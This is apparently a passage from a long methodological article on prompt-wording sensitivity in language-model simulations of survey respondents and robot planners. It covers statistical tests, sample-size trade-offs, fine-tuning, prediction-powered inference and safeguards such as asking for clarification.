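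Other choices can contribute more error than wording. Messing found that wording contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance on a safety benchmark, while the choice of judging model contributed 43.8 percent. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) used three equivalent wordings to simulate participants in psychology experiments. The score for reproducing human results varied by up to 13.3 percentage points across the wordings, but it always varied more across four designs for the simulated participant. A small pilot study can show which source matters before a researcher pays for the full simulation.

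A test's method can exaggerate or hide the effect of wording. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten questions about values, using 30 wordings of the instructions, and ran one wording ten times. For 49 of 117 usable combinations of model and question, the noise from wording and sampling was larger than the spread between models. They added the two standard deviations, which overstates the total noise if the sources are independent. Adding the variances instead would combine two standard deviations of 0.6 into 0.85 rather than 1.2, so in some of the 49 combinations the noise would no longer exceed the spread between models. By contrast, their settings for Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed its run-to-run variation, which makes that model look more reliable than it is.

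*Prompt Stability Scoring*, a method for models that label text, separately reports agreement between runs of the same prompt and agreement between wordings. It recommends a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.8 between runs, and investigating the cause if alpha is lower.

### Why more shoppers produce more false results

Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with sneakers, using a sign test that leaves out the wording term. With 50 personas, five wordings for each half of the comparison and five runs of each wording, the test found a false difference in 44 to 71 percent of trials for eight of the ten models, against a nominal rate of 5 percent. The rate was 35 percent for Qwen3 4B and zero for Qwen3 0.6B, which always answered yes.

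Their statistical model explains why. Persona i has a basic probability p_i of saying yes, and wording j changes it to p_ij:

logit(p_ij) = logit(p_i) + u_j + v_ij

Applying the shifts to logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) keeps the shifted probability between 0 and 1. The shift u_j affects every persona that receives wording j, while v_ij is specific to one persona. ρ is the share of the variance of these shifts that comes from u_j, and also the correlation between the shifts of two personas with the same wording. If ρ is above zero, personas that share a wording are not independent observations.

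Helm and Priebe estimated ρ at 0.09 to 0.48 for the nine models whose answers varied. Their estimates imply a standard deviation of about 1.06 for Ministral 14B's shared shift. A wording one standard deviation above the average would raise a shopper's chance of saying yes from 50 to 74 percent, and one equally far below would lower it to 26 percent.

Suppose two messages describe identical products, but the wordings of one happen to be more persuasive, so each persona has a 70 percent chance of favouring it. If there are no ties, the sign test detects a difference 15 percent of the time with 10 personas, 78 percent with 50 and 98 percent with 100. The personas do favour one message, but because of its wording rather than the product.

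When Helm and Priebe doubled the runs per wording from five to ten, the sign test's rate of false results with 50 personas stayed the same or rose for every model. Doubling the number of wordings made little difference. Averaging over more wordings shrinks the shift that the personas share, but it shrinks the differences between them in the same proportion, so the personas still shift in the same direction.

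The false differences arise because each message has its own wordings. If both messages begin "I'd like to buy a pair of", the shift caused by that phrase largely cancels when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. It doesn't cancel completely if one product is more popular. A shift of 1 on the logit scale raises 50 percent to 73 percent and 90 percent to 96 percent, which narrows a gap of 40 points to 23. But a shift that is identical for both messages cannot create a gap where there was none or reverse an existing one, so researchers should use matched wordings where they can. Matching does not remove a shift that affects only one message, such as the effect of calling sneakers "trainers".

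### The permutation test

Helm and Priebe replace the sign test with a permutation test that treats wordings, rather than personas, as the independent observations. It works as follows:

1. For each wording of each message, average the answers over all personas and runs.
2. Pair each wording of one message with a wording of the other, and subtract to get one difference per pair.
3. Average the differences.
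4. Recalculate this average for every possible pattern of plus and minus signs on the differences.
5. Count the patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one, including the real pattern itself. Their share of all patterns is the p-value.

If neither message is more persuasive and both sets of wordings are of the same kind, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The observed pattern of signs should then be as likely as any other. Adding personas makes each difference more precise but does not add differences to the test.

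In this invented example, a researcher compares boots with sneakers, using six pairs of wordings.

| Pair | Yes to boots | Yes to sneakers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 44% | 8 |
| 2 | 47% | 45% | 2 |
| 3 | 60% | 48% | 12 |
| 4 | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| 5 | 49% | 46% | 3 |
| 6 | 58% | 51% | 7 |

The average difference is 6.2 points. The six differences can have 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs. Only two patterns give an average at least 6.2 points from zero, the observed one with six plus signs and the one with six minus signs, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

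If the second difference were −2 instead of 2, the average would still be 5.5 points. But four of the 64 sign patterns would give an average at least that far from zero: the observed pattern, the pattern with the 2 made positive, and each of those with every sign reversed. The p-value would be 4/64, or 0.0625, which is no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

Helm and Priebe ran their test on the sneaker comparison with 50 personas, five wordings and five runs. They report that it found a false difference in 2 to 7 percent of trials for the nine models whose answers varied. Each figure comes from 200 trials, so a true rate of 5 percent could produce results anywhere in that range.

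*Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, Priebe and Helm, 2025) describes an earlier, related method by the same researchers for testing whether a model's yes/no answers to one query differ from its answers to another. The test compares the first query with a collection of equivalent wordings of the second, rather than a single wording, so a difference no larger than those within the collection does not count as a finding.

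### How many wordings the test needs

With M pairs of wordings, there are 2^M possible patterns of signs. The observed pattern and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^M. With five pairs, that minimum is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test cannot reach significance at the 5 percent level, however large the effect. It needs at least six pairs to reach that level and at least eight to reach the 1 percent level. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the same minimum of six for a sign-flip test on grouped data. The statistical software company GraphPad lists the same smallest p-values for the Wilcoxon matched-pairs test, 0.062 with five pairs and 0.031 with six.

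With one pair of wordings, the only patterns are the observed difference and the same difference with its sign reversed. Both are equally far from zero, so the p-value is always 1, even with a million personas. This contradicts Helm and Priebe's claim that adding personas alone can give the test full power, meaning that it would always detect a real effect. Even with six or more pairs, adding personas does not shrink the unmatched part of the shared shift, which can keep the power below 100 percent.

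The reported power at five wordings has the same problem. It reaches 67 percent for Qwen3 14B, and the reported rate of false results is 2 to 7 percent, but both would be zero with an exact two-sided sign-flip test. Significant results would be possible with a one-sided test, whose smallest p-value is 0.031, or with a count that leaves out the real pattern and its mirror image.

Another test shuffles the wordings between the two messages instead of flipping signs. Ten wordings can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the two-sided p-value can be as low as 0.008. With four wordings of each message, the test can still reach the 5 percent level. It is also sensible when the two lists of wordings are unrelated, because pairing them would be arbitrary. When each wording of one message matches a wording of the other, the sign-flip test is better because it keeps the pairs together.

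With 20 pairs there are more than a million patterns, so software usually draws a random sample of them. Cai and colleagues require the sample to include the real pattern, because the test can otherwise give too many false results.

### More wordings before more runs

The table shows the power that Helm and Priebe report for detecting a difference between boots and sneakers. All four columns use 100 prompts per persona for each message.

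| Model | 10 personas, 5 wordings, 20 runs | 10 personas, 20 wordings, 5 runs | 50 personas, 5 wordings, 20 runs | 50 personas, 20 wordings, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 49% | 16% | 67% |
| Ministral 14B | 52% | 85% | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 20% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28% | 73% | 29% | 90% |

For Ministral 14B, 10 personas with 20 wordings gave 85 percent power, while 50 personas with five wordings gave 49 percent despite needing five times as many prompts. With five wordings, increasing the runs from five to 20 never raised power by more than 5 percentage points for any model. Power with five wordings should be zero under the exact sign-flip test, which would make the advantage of 20 wordings even larger.

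In further simulations, Helm and Priebe varied how they divided a fixed budget among wordings, personas and runs. Using ten times as many wordings as personas or runs gave the highest statistical power in nearly all settings. This result applies to detecting a difference between messages, but a researcher who wants to describe a varied population still needs enough personas to represent it. Someone also has to check every added paraphrase.

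Li, Tan and colleagues found that repetition has a similar limit in robots that follow instructions, reducing random errors but not the error that comes from the wording. Rewording an instruction lowered the success rate of OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, from 85.6 to 47.6 percent. Sampling four actions from the same reworded instruction and choosing the most central one raised the rate by 10.4 points, but it was still 27.6 points lower than with the original instruction.

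Testing more paraphrases on one language model does not show whether another model would give the same result. The result favoured sneakers with Ministral 8B and boots with Qwen3 8B, and the effect did not grow steadily with model size in either family. But the evidence for this reversal is weak. With 50 personas and 20 wordings, the test would detect the Qwen3 8B effect only 7 percent of the time, barely above its false-positive rate. Helm and Priebe's advice to repeat a study with several models is still sound, provided the researcher tests each model's effect and does not just compare the signs.

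### The matching check for a planner

For a robot, the test measures whether rewording the prompt changes the action the planner chooses. The researcher paraphrases the prompt describing the person and situation, obtains predicted probabilities from each paraphrase, and runs the planner with each set of probabilities. The action-change rate is the share of paraphrases that lead to an action other than the most common one.

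This rate does not show how much the changes matter, so the researcher also calculates the reward lost under each wording:

loss for wording j = Q(best action) − Q(action chosen with wording j)

Q is the expected reward defined earlier. Both values must be calculated with the same reference probabilities, ideally the rates at which real people responded. If no human data exist, the average prediction over all wordings can serve as the reference, but the loss then measures disagreement between wordings rather than how much reward the person would actually lose.

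Suppose seven of ten paraphrases in the utensil task lead the robot to fail on purpose with the scissors, and three lead it to hand them over properly. The action-change rate is then 30 percent. The loss depends on how people really behave.

| Chance that people accept the knife | Reward lost per wrong choice | Average loss over ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 93% after a good handover, 10% after a failure (rates observed by Zhang and Soh) | 6.3 | 1.9 |
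| 60% after a good handover, 35% after a failure (invented) | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The same action-change rate leads to a loss more than twelve times as large in the first case. A designer might accept the second result but should not let the robot act on the first.

Here the loss comes entirely from the predictions, because the planner always chooses the best action for the probabilities it receives. A language model that chooses the action itself can also make a poor choice given its own predictions. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these two losses. Inaccurate probabilities caused most of the loss in a weather-forecasting task, while poor choices caused a larger share in a clinical task. Paraphrasing can affect both, so a researcher testing such a robot should record the model's probabilities as well as its action.

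Wording tests on robots, like those on surveys, need a baseline from repeated runs. When Li, Tan and colleagues ran the same robot model twice from each of 500 starting positions with the same instructions, the two attempts ended differently in 4 percent of cases. A paraphrase that changed 4 percent of outcomes would therefore have no more effect than repeating the original instructions.

In tasks with several steps, the check should cover the whole sequence of actions. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested language models on such tasks and found that paraphrases and synonyms usually left the first action unchanged, but the models' reasoning diverged from the second step onwards. A test of the first action alone would have missed much of this effect. The loss should also include the rewards of all later steps, because a different early action can put the robot in a situation it would not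 otherwise have faced.

A planner that ignores the person entirely would have an action-change rate of zero, so the check also needs prompt changes that should alter the action. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) includes such changes in its test of medical decisions, comparing identical prompts, paraphrases that change 20 to 100 percent of the words in a key phrase, and versions that reverse the patient's preference. A robot researcher could do the same by reversing a fact about the person, such as whether they trust the robot.

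Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, applied both kinds of change to choices among a robot's possible actions. GLM-5, the best of the four models, answered both versions correctly in 96 percent of pairs when only the wording changed and in 84 percent when the task changed. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 66 and 47 percent. All four models did worse when they had to change the action than when they had to keep it. A test that used only paraphrases would have missed the errors on changed tasks.

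## Reducing the sensitivity and checking against real people

Qwen3 0.6B output "yes" for every product question that Helm and Priebe asked, so no paraphrase changed its predictions. The model would pass any test of wording sensitivity, but a company could not use its predictions to learn what shoppers want.

The average squared error of a set of wordings has two parts:

average squared error = (average prediction − real value)² + average squared distance of the wordings from their own average

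In the previous section's invented example, four wordings predicted that 52, 60, 49 and 59 percent of people would say yes. The average prediction is 55, and the average squared distance from it is 21.5. If 54 percent of real people say yes, differences between wordings account for 96 percent of the average squared error. If only 40 percent say yes, those differences account for 9 percent, and a method that made all four wordings predict 55 would leave the simulation almost as wrong as before. Researchers need answers from real people to tell which case applies.

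### Comparing a model with simple baselines

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with a simpler method's accuracy on the same task. Chen and colleagues split each survey's respondents in half, fitted four simple predictors to one half, and compared them with the language models on people from the other half. One predictor always gave the most common answer, another was the lookup table described earlier, and the other two were a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines 300 decision trees. The test covered 993 answers from the General Social Survey and 1,458 from the World Values Survey.

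The regression was a stronger baseline than the lookup table on the General Social Survey. It was right 62.2 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent for both the table and the best language model. On the World Values Survey, the best language model still did worse than the table when near misses earned partial credit, missing by 1.83 scale points on average compared with the table's 1.74.

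Chen and colleagues also worked out how the errors would affect a common business decision, choosing which group of people to target. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four and picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases. On the World Values Survey, in up to 41 percent of cases, simulated groups differed by at least 25 percentage points where real groups differed by no more than 10. Larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

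Two audits of one questionnaire asked whether simulated answers also fit together as real ones do. *Plausible but Not Valid*, from August 2026, used the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 statements about their work and their attitudes to change. The researchers gave 37 language models the profiles of real respondents, 100 of them in the main comparison, and scored the simulated samples from 0 to 1. As the follow-up audit calculates it, the score is

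score = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G

D measures how closely the distribution of simulated answers to each statement matches that of real people's answers, and C measures how closely the correlations between statements match. R compares how consistently simulated and real people answer statements from the same scale. M compares the strength of one chain of effects, from attitudes through engagement to performance, and G compares differences between demographic groups.

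The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers, scored 0.82 when fitted only to other respondents' answers. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89, but they had an advantage because those people were also among the 263 in the reference data.

The simulated respondents varied their answers too little. A regression trained on those answers predicted real people's outcomes worse than guessing the average would. Instructing the model to avoid bias did not fully fix this, nor did showing it examples of real people's answers.

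The October follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), corrected the scoring of 13 statements for which agreement means a low score. The correction changed the models' ranking but not the main conclusion. The audit covered 47 language models that write text and 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a scale. Most of the decision models give the same output every time, but all 14 predicted each person's answers worse than a forecast based only on how often other respondents gave each answer.

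The profiles were part of the problem, since a regression that used them improved on those frequencies by only 1.0 percent. Rewording a prompt that contains only a profile is therefore unlikely to help much with predicting individuals, but adding more information about the person may help. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes "digital twins", for which the prompt includes someone's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite a study of 1,052 Americans in which simulations built from interviews predicted people's answers almost as well as those people repeated their own answers when asked again. Simulations built from demographic traits alone did worse.

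Summary scores can also be noisy. In the October audit, a second sample of 100 real people scored below the best language models, so a sample of this size cannot show whether a model is better or worse than real respondents. A good result also may not carry over to the next version of a model. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it did not score reliably higher in any of the ten.

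*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* expresses such comparisons as a number of people. The equivalent sample size that *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines is the smallest number of real respondents, N, from which a simple model can learn to predict as well as the language model:

N* = min{N : e_N ≤ e_LLM}

Suppose a regression has a prediction error of 0.9 points after training on 50 people, 0.8 after 100 and 0.7 after 200. A language model with an error of 0.8 points then predicts as well as the regression trained on 100 people. In an experiment, researchers can calculate this equivalent number of people separately for predictions about treated people, untreated people and the effect of the treatment.

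The human answers must also match the quantity that the researcher wants to predict, because one kind of accuracy does not imply another. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point in its title, and the conflict between agreement and fit in Huang and Lee's data also illustrates it. After their test with altered moral scenarios, Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to repeat the validation for each experiment.

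### Averaging over many prompts

The simplest remedy is to run many paraphrases of the prompt and average the predictions. The squared error of the averaged prediction is never larger than the average squared error of the individual wordings, and the formula above gives the difference. When the predictions are distributions, the averaged prediction's Wasserstein distance from people's answers is also never larger than the average distance for the individual wordings.

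In the earlier bus-fare example, the predictions from the two wordings were 0.20 and 0.40 away from the nurses' real answers. Their average is only 0.10 away, because one predicted level of agreement was too low and the other too high. If both had been too low, the errors would not have cancelled, and averaging would have done no better than picking a wording at random.

Averaging across wordings can also make a simulation look more realistic than it is. If the model predicts that everybody says yes under one wording and that everybody says no under another, the average is an even split. That might match the population even though the model has not identified who says yes.

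The best-known success of pooled simulations is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, which Cummins cites. It covered 70 survey experiments and found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and 476 real effects. Pooling many simulated people reduces errors specific to one persona, but the correlation does not show how much averaging over wordings contributes. Measuring that would require comparing predictions from one wording with predictions averaged over many.

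The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the measured effects in studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, so memorization cannot explain the whole result. In a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

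The economist Steve Bickley, describing the published study, reports that GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Averaging over more prompts would not correct an exaggeration that all the prompts share. Halving the predictions might, but a researcher needs real experiments to find the right factor and to check that it applies to a new topic.

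The price of averaging is one set of model calls for every wording, plus the work of checking the paraphrases.

### Rewording questions to reduce socially desirable answers

Some researchers look for a better wording instead of averaging over several. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* on sensitive topics, where models tend to choose the answer that sounds most acceptable. They used three models to simulate 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies and compared the totals with real answers to ten questions.

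The researchers tested four changes to the prompt. One made the questions neutral and put them in the third person ("How would this respondent assess…"). Another reversed the meaning of a question. The other two added text before the question, one telling the model to value logic and evidence and the other assuring it that nobody would judge its answers.

To measure the bias, Chapala and colleagues labelled the socially desirable answer to nine of the questions. For example, the socially desirable answer on health insurance was to increase government spending. If 70 percent of simulated people and 50 percent of real people chose that answer, the gap would be 0.20. The table shows the average size of the gap under the original wording and how each change affected it. An asterisk marks changes whose effects were consistent enough across questions to be statistically reliable.

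| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Neutral, third person | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reversed meaning (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to value logic | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

The neutral wording helped two models on average and hurt the third. On same-sex marriage, Llama 3.1 70B already chose the desirable answer less often than real people did, and the neutral wording widened the gap. The promise not to judge, which survey researchers use to put people at ease, made GPT-4.1-mini's answers less realistic. Reversing the meaning was especially unreliable on a question about gender roles, probably because the reversed version asked about a different arrangement of work and family.

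Third-person framing on its own did better than the full rewrite. It reliably reduced the gap for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and brought Llama's overall distribution closer to people's. But in Huang and Lee's study of vaccine questions, a third-person prompt moved the distribution further from people's answers in three of six cases. Researchers therefore can't assume that the third person will help, and still need to compare the results with human data.

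The desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on every question that had one, so the gap may partly measure political bias. People answered the original questions, not the neutral ones. If people would also answer the neutral version differently, a closer match to their original answers does not mean the model simulates them better.

This kind of rewording takes little effort, but researchers need human answers to find a wording that works. They should choose the wording using one set of people and questions and test it on another. Zhang and Soh's rewrite of their trust prompt, for example, still needs to be tested on new cases.

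### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. The researcher shows the model many personas and questions, along with the answers real people gave, and adjusts its parameters to make those answers more probable.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and used them to train Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. On studies that were not in the training data, the trained model's predictions matched the distributions of human answers 26 percent better than the original model's and 13 percent better than GPT-4o's.

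Testing a fine-tuned model on whole studies left out of its training matters because the model may learn the answers to particular questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite a model trained on the General Social Survey that predicted missing answers well but was less accurate on questions that had never been in the survey.

A model that fits human answers better is not guaranteed to be less sensitive to wording. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, reversing the option labels still shifted the answers of both fine-tuned models. Researchers could train a model on several paraphrases of each question, all paired with the same human answer, but this may not remove the sensitivity. The robot model π0 was trained on rephrased instructions, and its success still depended on whether "Pepsi" was capitalized.

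Fine-tuning also takes the most setup of these remedies, because it needs a large set of relevant human answers and a model that the researcher can train. Telling the model how the experiment works is easier and reduced errors in Gui and Toubia's study, but the remaining errors were much larger than those after fine-tuning.

### Combining a small human sample with many simulated answers

Researchers who have some human answers can use them to correct the simulation. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced one such method in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), which *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) cites. The researcher surveys n people and has the model predict their answers. The model also predicts the answers of N personas who represent the whole population. The estimate is

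estimate = ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n)

where ȳ is the average real answer, f̄_n is the average prediction for the same people, and f̄_N is the average prediction for the N personas. With λ = 0, this is the ordinary survey result. With λ = 1, it is the simulated average plus a correction for the model's average error among the people surveyed.

In an invented example, a researcher surveys 200 people at random and simulates 10,000. Among the 200, 51 percent say yes, but the model predicts that 60 percent will. Among the 10,000, it predicts 62 percent. With λ = 1, the estimate is 51 + (62 − 60) = 53 percent.

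The standard error is

√(Var(y − λf)/n + λ²Var(f)/N)

and the value of λ that makes it smallest is

λ = Cov(y, f) / [Var(f)(1 + n/N)]

The table shows the estimates and standard errors for two models. Both predict an overall rate of 60 percent for the 200 people, but one matches more of their individual answers.

| Method | Model right about 79% of the 200 people | Model right about 64% |
|---|---|---|
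| Survey alone (λ = 0) | 51.0% ± 3.5 | 51.0% ± 3.5 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 53.0% ± 3.2 | 53.0% ± 4.2 |
| Best λ | 52.2% ± 2.9 (λ = 0.59) | 51.6% ± 3.4 (λ = 0.28) |

With the better model and the best λ, the result is as precise as a survey of about 300 people. With the worse model, the full correction is less precise than the survey alone, and even the best λ improves precision only as much as surveying about 17 more people would.

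The method keeps many effects of wording from biasing the estimate. If a paraphrase raises every prediction by eight points, f̄_N and f̄_n both rise by eight and the estimate stays the same. A wording that makes predictions track individuals less closely makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. This holds only if the researcher uses the same model and prompt for both groups, surveys a random sample and gives the personas the population's true mix of traits. Choosing the prompt or λ after seeing the estimates can still introduce bias.

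The gain depends on how well the predictions agree with individual people's answers, and in many simulations they agree poorly. If N is much larger than n and r is the correlation between predictions and real answers, the best λ makes n respondents as informative as n/(1 − r²). The highest correlation Cummins found on the just-world scale was 0.40, which would be equivalent to having 19 percent more respondents. On the gut-feelings scale the highest was 0.22, equivalent to about 5 percent more.

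For experiments, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) treats predictions as extra measurements to use alongside participants' answers, not as replacements for participants. Van Loon and Kanopka explain when four estimators that use predictions this way improve precision, and they provide software to help researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

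### Safeguards for planners

A robot has to choose one action even when paraphrases of its prompt give different results. A designer could have it choose the action with the best average score across paraphrases, or the one with the best worst-case score. The two rules can select different actions, as this invented version of the utensil task shows. The robot is about to pass the scissors, and the knife comes next.

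| Wording | Accepts knife after a good handover | Accepts knife after a deliberate failure | Score, good handover | Score, deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| B | 40% | 30% | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| C | 90% | 55% | −8.0 | −6.5 |
| Average | 53% | 37% | −4.3 | −4.7 |
| Worst | | | −8.0 | −6.5 |

The robot would choose a good handover if it planned for the average prediction across wordings, but it would fail on purpose if it planned for the worst case. Planning for the worst case limits the damage if the prediction from wording C is right, but it also means that one badly written paraphrase can determine what the robot does. Neither rule helps if every wording leads to the same mistake, such as predicting that trust never changes. Both also multiply the number of model calls, which may slow the robot down. Planning across paraphrases is still an untested proposal.

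A robot could also stop and ask the person when paraphrases of an instruction lead to different plans, for example when fewer than nine in ten lead to the same action. Researchers have tested robots that ask for help, but they used unclear instructions rather than differences between paraphrases. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) describes an earlier system, KnowNo, which calibrates its uncertainty and asks for help when more than one option remains plausible.

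In their own system, a language model scores each instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, for mentioning things that don't exist, and for contradicting the robot's map. The overall risk is a weighted average:

R = 0.3 × ambiguity + 0.4 × missing things + 0.3 × contradiction

The robot acts if R is at most 0.30, asks if R is between 0.30 and 0.70, and refuses if it is higher. But an average can hide one serious problem. If someone sends the robot to a piano that almost certainly isn't there, scores of 0, 0.9 and 0 give an R of only 0.36, so the robot would ask instead of refusing. Sobczak and colleagues therefore added separate limits for individual scores, and a score above 0.80 for missing things always leads to a refusal. On 206 instructions, 111 of them faulty or unclear, the system was substantially better than ordinary language-model planners at noticing ambiguity and rejecting contradictions.

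Asking works when the person has information that the robot needs. Participants in the utensil study didn't know that the robot would drop the knife, so most of those who accepted it would probably also have said yes to "Shall I pass the knife?" The robot would have to tell them about its limitation first. Frequent questions also take up the person's time, so a designer has to weigh the interruptions against the mistakes they prevent.

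The third safeguard is to give the language model a smaller part of the decision. Zhang and Soh's model got a comparison of distances wrong that one line of ordinary code could have made. The code's result would not depend on how the prompt was worded, though it would still depend on the distance sensor working properly.

Dash and colleagues similarly used a separate model, rather than the language model, for the probability of a dropped object. Software also removes invalid predictions from the language model's output, and the planner's rewards encourage the robot to pick up fragile objects itself or to keep a mop nearby. The researchers tested the system only in simulation, using random errors they designed in place of real human errors. They did not test whether it was less sensitive to paraphrases.

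### Checks for three uses

A simulation used to pilot a questionnaire only has to find problems worth investigating. Researchers can include a few questions with known faults to see whether the simulation exposes them. They can then repeat the simulation with several wordings of the instructions and keep the problems that recur. A small pilot with real people should follow, because a model may give sensible, consistent answers to questions that confuse people or make them hesitate.

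Researchers should not use simulated effects to set the sample size of the main study. The sample an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if a simulation predicts an effect twice as large as the real one, they will recruit only a quarter of the people required. A study planned to detect the effect 80 percent of the time would then detect it only about 29 percent of the time.

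Estimating public opinion requires a random sample of real people answering the exact question. The researcher should choose the prompts in advance, use held-out respondents to compare the model with a lookup table and a regression, and report the estimate that combines model predictions with survey answers next to the survey result alone. Any claim about a subgroup needs human data from that subgroup, since models exaggerate differences between groups. A permutation test over paraphrases can show whether the gap between two messages exceeds the effect of wording, but human answers still have to confirm the gap.

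Before a robot acts near a person, its designer should run the planner on checked paraphrases and on prompts with changed facts, and use human response rates to calculate the loss from wrong actions. Tests with people can start with recorded videos, as Zhang and Soh's did, before anyone handles a real object. Some actions should not depend on a prediction. For example, if a robot always drops knives, a fixed rule against offering them works however the prompt is worded.
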